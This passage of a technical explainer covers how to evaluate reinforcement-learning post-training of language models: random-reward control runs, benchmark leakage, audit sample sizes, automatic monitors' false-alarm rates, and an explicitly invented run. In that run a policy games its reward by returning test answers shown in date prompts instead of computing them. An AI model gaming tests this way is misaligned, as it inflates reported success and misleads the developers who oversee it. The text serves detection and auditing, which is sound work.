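An early version of the model gained less than a point from either true or random rewards. A version from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 79.5 points on average from true rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. After a little further training on more selective data, the model started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal *dormant ability*, meaning skills a model has but doesn't yet use reliably.

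Accuracy and rollout quality don't fully explain the difference. In another experiment, the last two versions trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9.

Random rewards may bring out something quite shallow. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% without seeing a valid problem. When they also removed the instruction, it never got above 23%. Some of the gain could come from learning to lay out and finish an answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may only have found a better way to choose its words.

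The 68.5% is also the best result from 32 runs. Picking the best run requires an answer key, which reintroduces the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. The average change is a fairer measure. Across twelve versions from the later training stage, it ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

No single explanation fits all these results. Leaked problems and better formatting probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, while dormant ability better explains OLMo-2's gain on new problems. In either case, a higher score after training can come from something the model could already do.

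### Planning a control run

A control run should match the main run, especially in its prompts, and differ only in the link between responses and rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards can help when the training prompts are narrow and the model already favours the right answers, but raise entropy and damage the model when the prompts are broad. A control on different prompts could therefore make the same reward look either essential or useless.

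The simplest comparison is to subtract the control's gain from the main run's gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this is 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, which estimates how much the correct answers added. If the developer had used a faulty checker, the same subtraction would measure what the checker's verdicts added, including any gain from learned exploits.

One run of each kind isn't enough, as Oertell and colleagues' two seeds make plain. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and there are n runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

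s√(2/n)

With s = 5 points and three runs of each kind, the standard error is 4.1 points, so a difference of 7.7 points is less than two standard errors from zero. With eight runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 2.5 points and the same difference is convincing. Control runs can also split into two groups, as Mao and colleagues' eight runs did, with four reaching 59% or more. Reporting every run is therefore better than reporting only the average.

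The starting score needs to be measured as carefully as the final one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's score was well below what its developer or a standardised evaluation had measured. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model under proper settings. Better settings might also have raised the trained model's score, so a fair comparison tests both models with the same prompt, sampling temperature and length limit, chosen so that the starting model does well.

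Some of the fresh problems should differ from the training set in more than their numbers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes runs on a single subject that earned higher training rewards than runs on mixed subjects but did not necessarily do better on later tests. Training only on precise instructions raised scores on IFEval, a test of that skill, while scores for general chat fell. In the final mixed run, the seven-billion-parameter model gained 12.3 points on IFEval and 13.3 on IFBench. The IFBench gain is better evidence of a general skill, because the developers had used IFEval during development but not IFBench.

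Developers should test for leaked problems before reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that even a short GRPO run made ten common detection methods worse at detecting leaked questions, although the inflated scores remained.

### How many responses to audit

A control run can show that the reward made a difference, but an audit is needed to determine whether the reward was right. Audits can be used to correct training, and auditing a random sample can also measure the share of accepted responses that are wrong.

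If this share is q, the chance that n independently chosen responses contain no errors is (1 − q)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − q)

| True share of accepted errors | Responses needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the true error rate were above 1%, an audit of 300 responses would have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. As a rule of thumb, when an audit of n responses finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the true error rate is 3/n.

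Finding an error takes fewer responses than measuring how common errors are. If 3 of 59 responses are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the true error rate runs from 1.7% to 14%. Detecting a change in that rate takes even more responses. With 300 responses from each of two checkpoints, a rise from 2% to 5% is only about two standard errors, so small audits can easily miss an exploit that is becoming more common.

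These numbers assume that the responses are independent, but rollouts for the same prompt are not. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures among eight rollouts had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of that. At that correlation, the formula for correlated reward models implies that auditing all eight responses to each of 38 prompts, or 304 checks, would give about as much information as 65 independent checks. Spreading the sample over many prompts is much better.

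A smaller sample of rejected responses is also worth checking. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. When a checker rejects correct responses, a policy can be more competent than its reward indicates, and a run that seems to have stalled may be limited by the checker.

### When most alarms are false

Because people can check only a few hundred responses, developers may use an automatic monitor to search the rest. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of exploits and 5% of honest responses, and 1% of responses are exploits. Among 10,000 responses, it flags 95 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 honest responses. So only 95 of the 590 flagged responses, or 16%, are exploits.

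In general, if exploits make up a share π of responses, and the monitor has a detection rate s and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

| Share of exploits | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

When exploits are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few exploits. If 1% of cases are exploits, perfect detection would raise the share of flagged cases that are real exploits from 16% to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would raise it to about 91%.

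A second monitor with the same error rates also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A response that both flag then has a 78% chance of being an exploit. Monitors, like panels of judges, probably share many mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

A monitor whose flags are correct 16% of the time is still useful for choosing which responses to read, because a flagged response is 16 times as likely to be an exploit as a randomly chosen one. As with disagreement among reward models, part of the audit should be random, to estimate what the monitor misses.

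### Auditors who make mistakes

The people or models who audit responses make the same two kinds of error. If an auditor recognises a share s of the wrong responses, the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1/s. Finding a 5% share then takes 85 responses instead of 59 when s is 0.7. If the auditor also condemns a share f of the correct responses, the share reported as wrong is

reported share = qs + (1 − q)f

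Rearranging gives an estimate of the true share:

q = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

The correction works poorly when f is large. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of right ones. If this model were the auditor, it would report 16.2% errors in a run that had none and 18.7% in a run where 5% of the accepted responses were wrong. With 300 responses, the standard error is over 2 percentage points, so the audit could hardly distinguish these runs. A person would have to review each response the model rejected.

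An auditor can also become less accurate as the policy improves. In another study in the same survey, a model that judged answers without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. If 5% of answers are wrong, the number of responses needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one rises from 87 to 351. The auditor's error rates should therefore be measured on recent responses that an expert has marked.

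### Sampling by type of prompt

Random sampling can miss an exploit that works only on rare prompts. Suppose 2% of accepted responses answer questions about dates, and half of those are wrong. These errors make up 1% of all accepted responses, so a random sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including one. If the auditor instead takes ten responses from each of ten prompt types, including dates, the chance of missing the date errors is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

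To estimate the overall share from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each type by its share of accepted responses. A plain average over the ten types would give 5%, because it counts the rare date questions as a tenth of the total. The results for each type are often more useful than the overall figure, since they show where the policy can be trusted.

### Telling four cases apart

The table gives the usual pattern for each case, assuming that any skill, memorised answer or exploit has become reliable.

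| Evidence | Mastery | Lucky success | Memorisation | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward in training | High | Near the guessing rate | High | High |
| Reward variance within groups | Low | Often high | Low | Low |
| Agreement between answers | High | Often low | High | Usually high |
| Policy entropy | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |
| Ensemble disagreement about reward | Low | Low, with high estimated noise | Low | Low |
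| Reward on fresh problems from the same checker | High | Near the guessing rate | Low | High |
| Audit of accepted answers | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Reasoning in accepted answers | Sound | Faulty or missing | Often doesn't support the answer | Varies |

The first five rows come from the training record or from models trained on it, and they look almost the same for mastery, memorisation and reward hacking. The checks in the next table distinguish the cases that are easiest to confuse.

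| Cases that look alike | Check that separates them |
|---|---|
| Mastery and memorisation | Fresh problems with a sound checker |
| Mastery and reward hacking | An audit against the intended task |
| Memorisation and reward hacking | The same audit, since memorised answers are right |
| Guessing and a sound but unreliable method | Reading the reasoning in several rollouts |
| A newly taught skill and an existing one brought out by training | A random-reward control over several seeds |

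In real runs, a policy often masters common prompts but relies on an exploit for rare ones. This is another reason to apply these checks to each type of prompt separately.

### An invented run, from log to verdict

The following run and all its numbers are invented. A developer trains a policy to write short Python functions. Each of her 2,000 prompts describes a function and shows four tests, and a program that passes all four earns a reward of 1. Of the prompts, 60% ask for functions that handle text, 30% for functions that handle numbers and 10% for functions that handle dates.

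| Logged quantity | Step 0 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward before filtering | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Share of silent groups | 38% | 77% |
| Policy entropy | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Most silent groups at step 300 contain only successes. Guessing is unlikely to explain them, because a program has to pass four tests, but the log is equally consistent with mastery, memorisation and reward hacking.

She first tries the policy on 400 new problems with the same mix of types and the same style of tests. It scores 0.89, so memorised answers can't explain much of the reward. Two more training runs with different seeds score 0.87 and 0.91. Three control runs with random rewards score 0.41, 0.33 and 0.43, while the starting model scores 0.35. The gain therefore depends on the test results and isn't just an existing habit that any reward would have strengthened.

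Next she audits 100 accepted programs of each type, all from different prompts. An engineer reads every program and runs extra tests, and a second engineer confirms each error.

| Type | Reward | Errors in 100 accepted programs | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.94 | 1 | 93% |
| Numbers | 0.88 | 2 | 86% |
| Dates | 0.82 | 46 | 44% |

Many of the date programs don't calculate dates; they look up the inputs displayed in the prompt and return the expected results. The new problems also displayed their tests, so the exploit worked there too and was not visible in the score of 0.89. Weighted by type, 5.3% of accepted programs are wrong, and the overall success rate is about 86% instead of 91%.

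To find out whether training caused the problem, she audits 100 accepted date programs from step 100. The reward for date functions was then 0.55, and 12 of the 100 programs were wrong, which gives a true success rate of 48%. By step 300 the reward had risen to 0.82, while true success was 44%. The decline in true success is within the sampling error, but the reward rose by 27 points with no sign of improvement in the task, which is reward hacking. In smaller audits of the other two seeds, she finds 13 and 15 errors in 30 date programs, so the reward hacking isn't confined to one run.

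She judges the policy competent at text and number functions of the kind she tested, though up to 5% of the accepted text programs and 7% of the accepted number programs could be wrong. She rejects it for date functions, hides the date tests from the prompts, and trains again.
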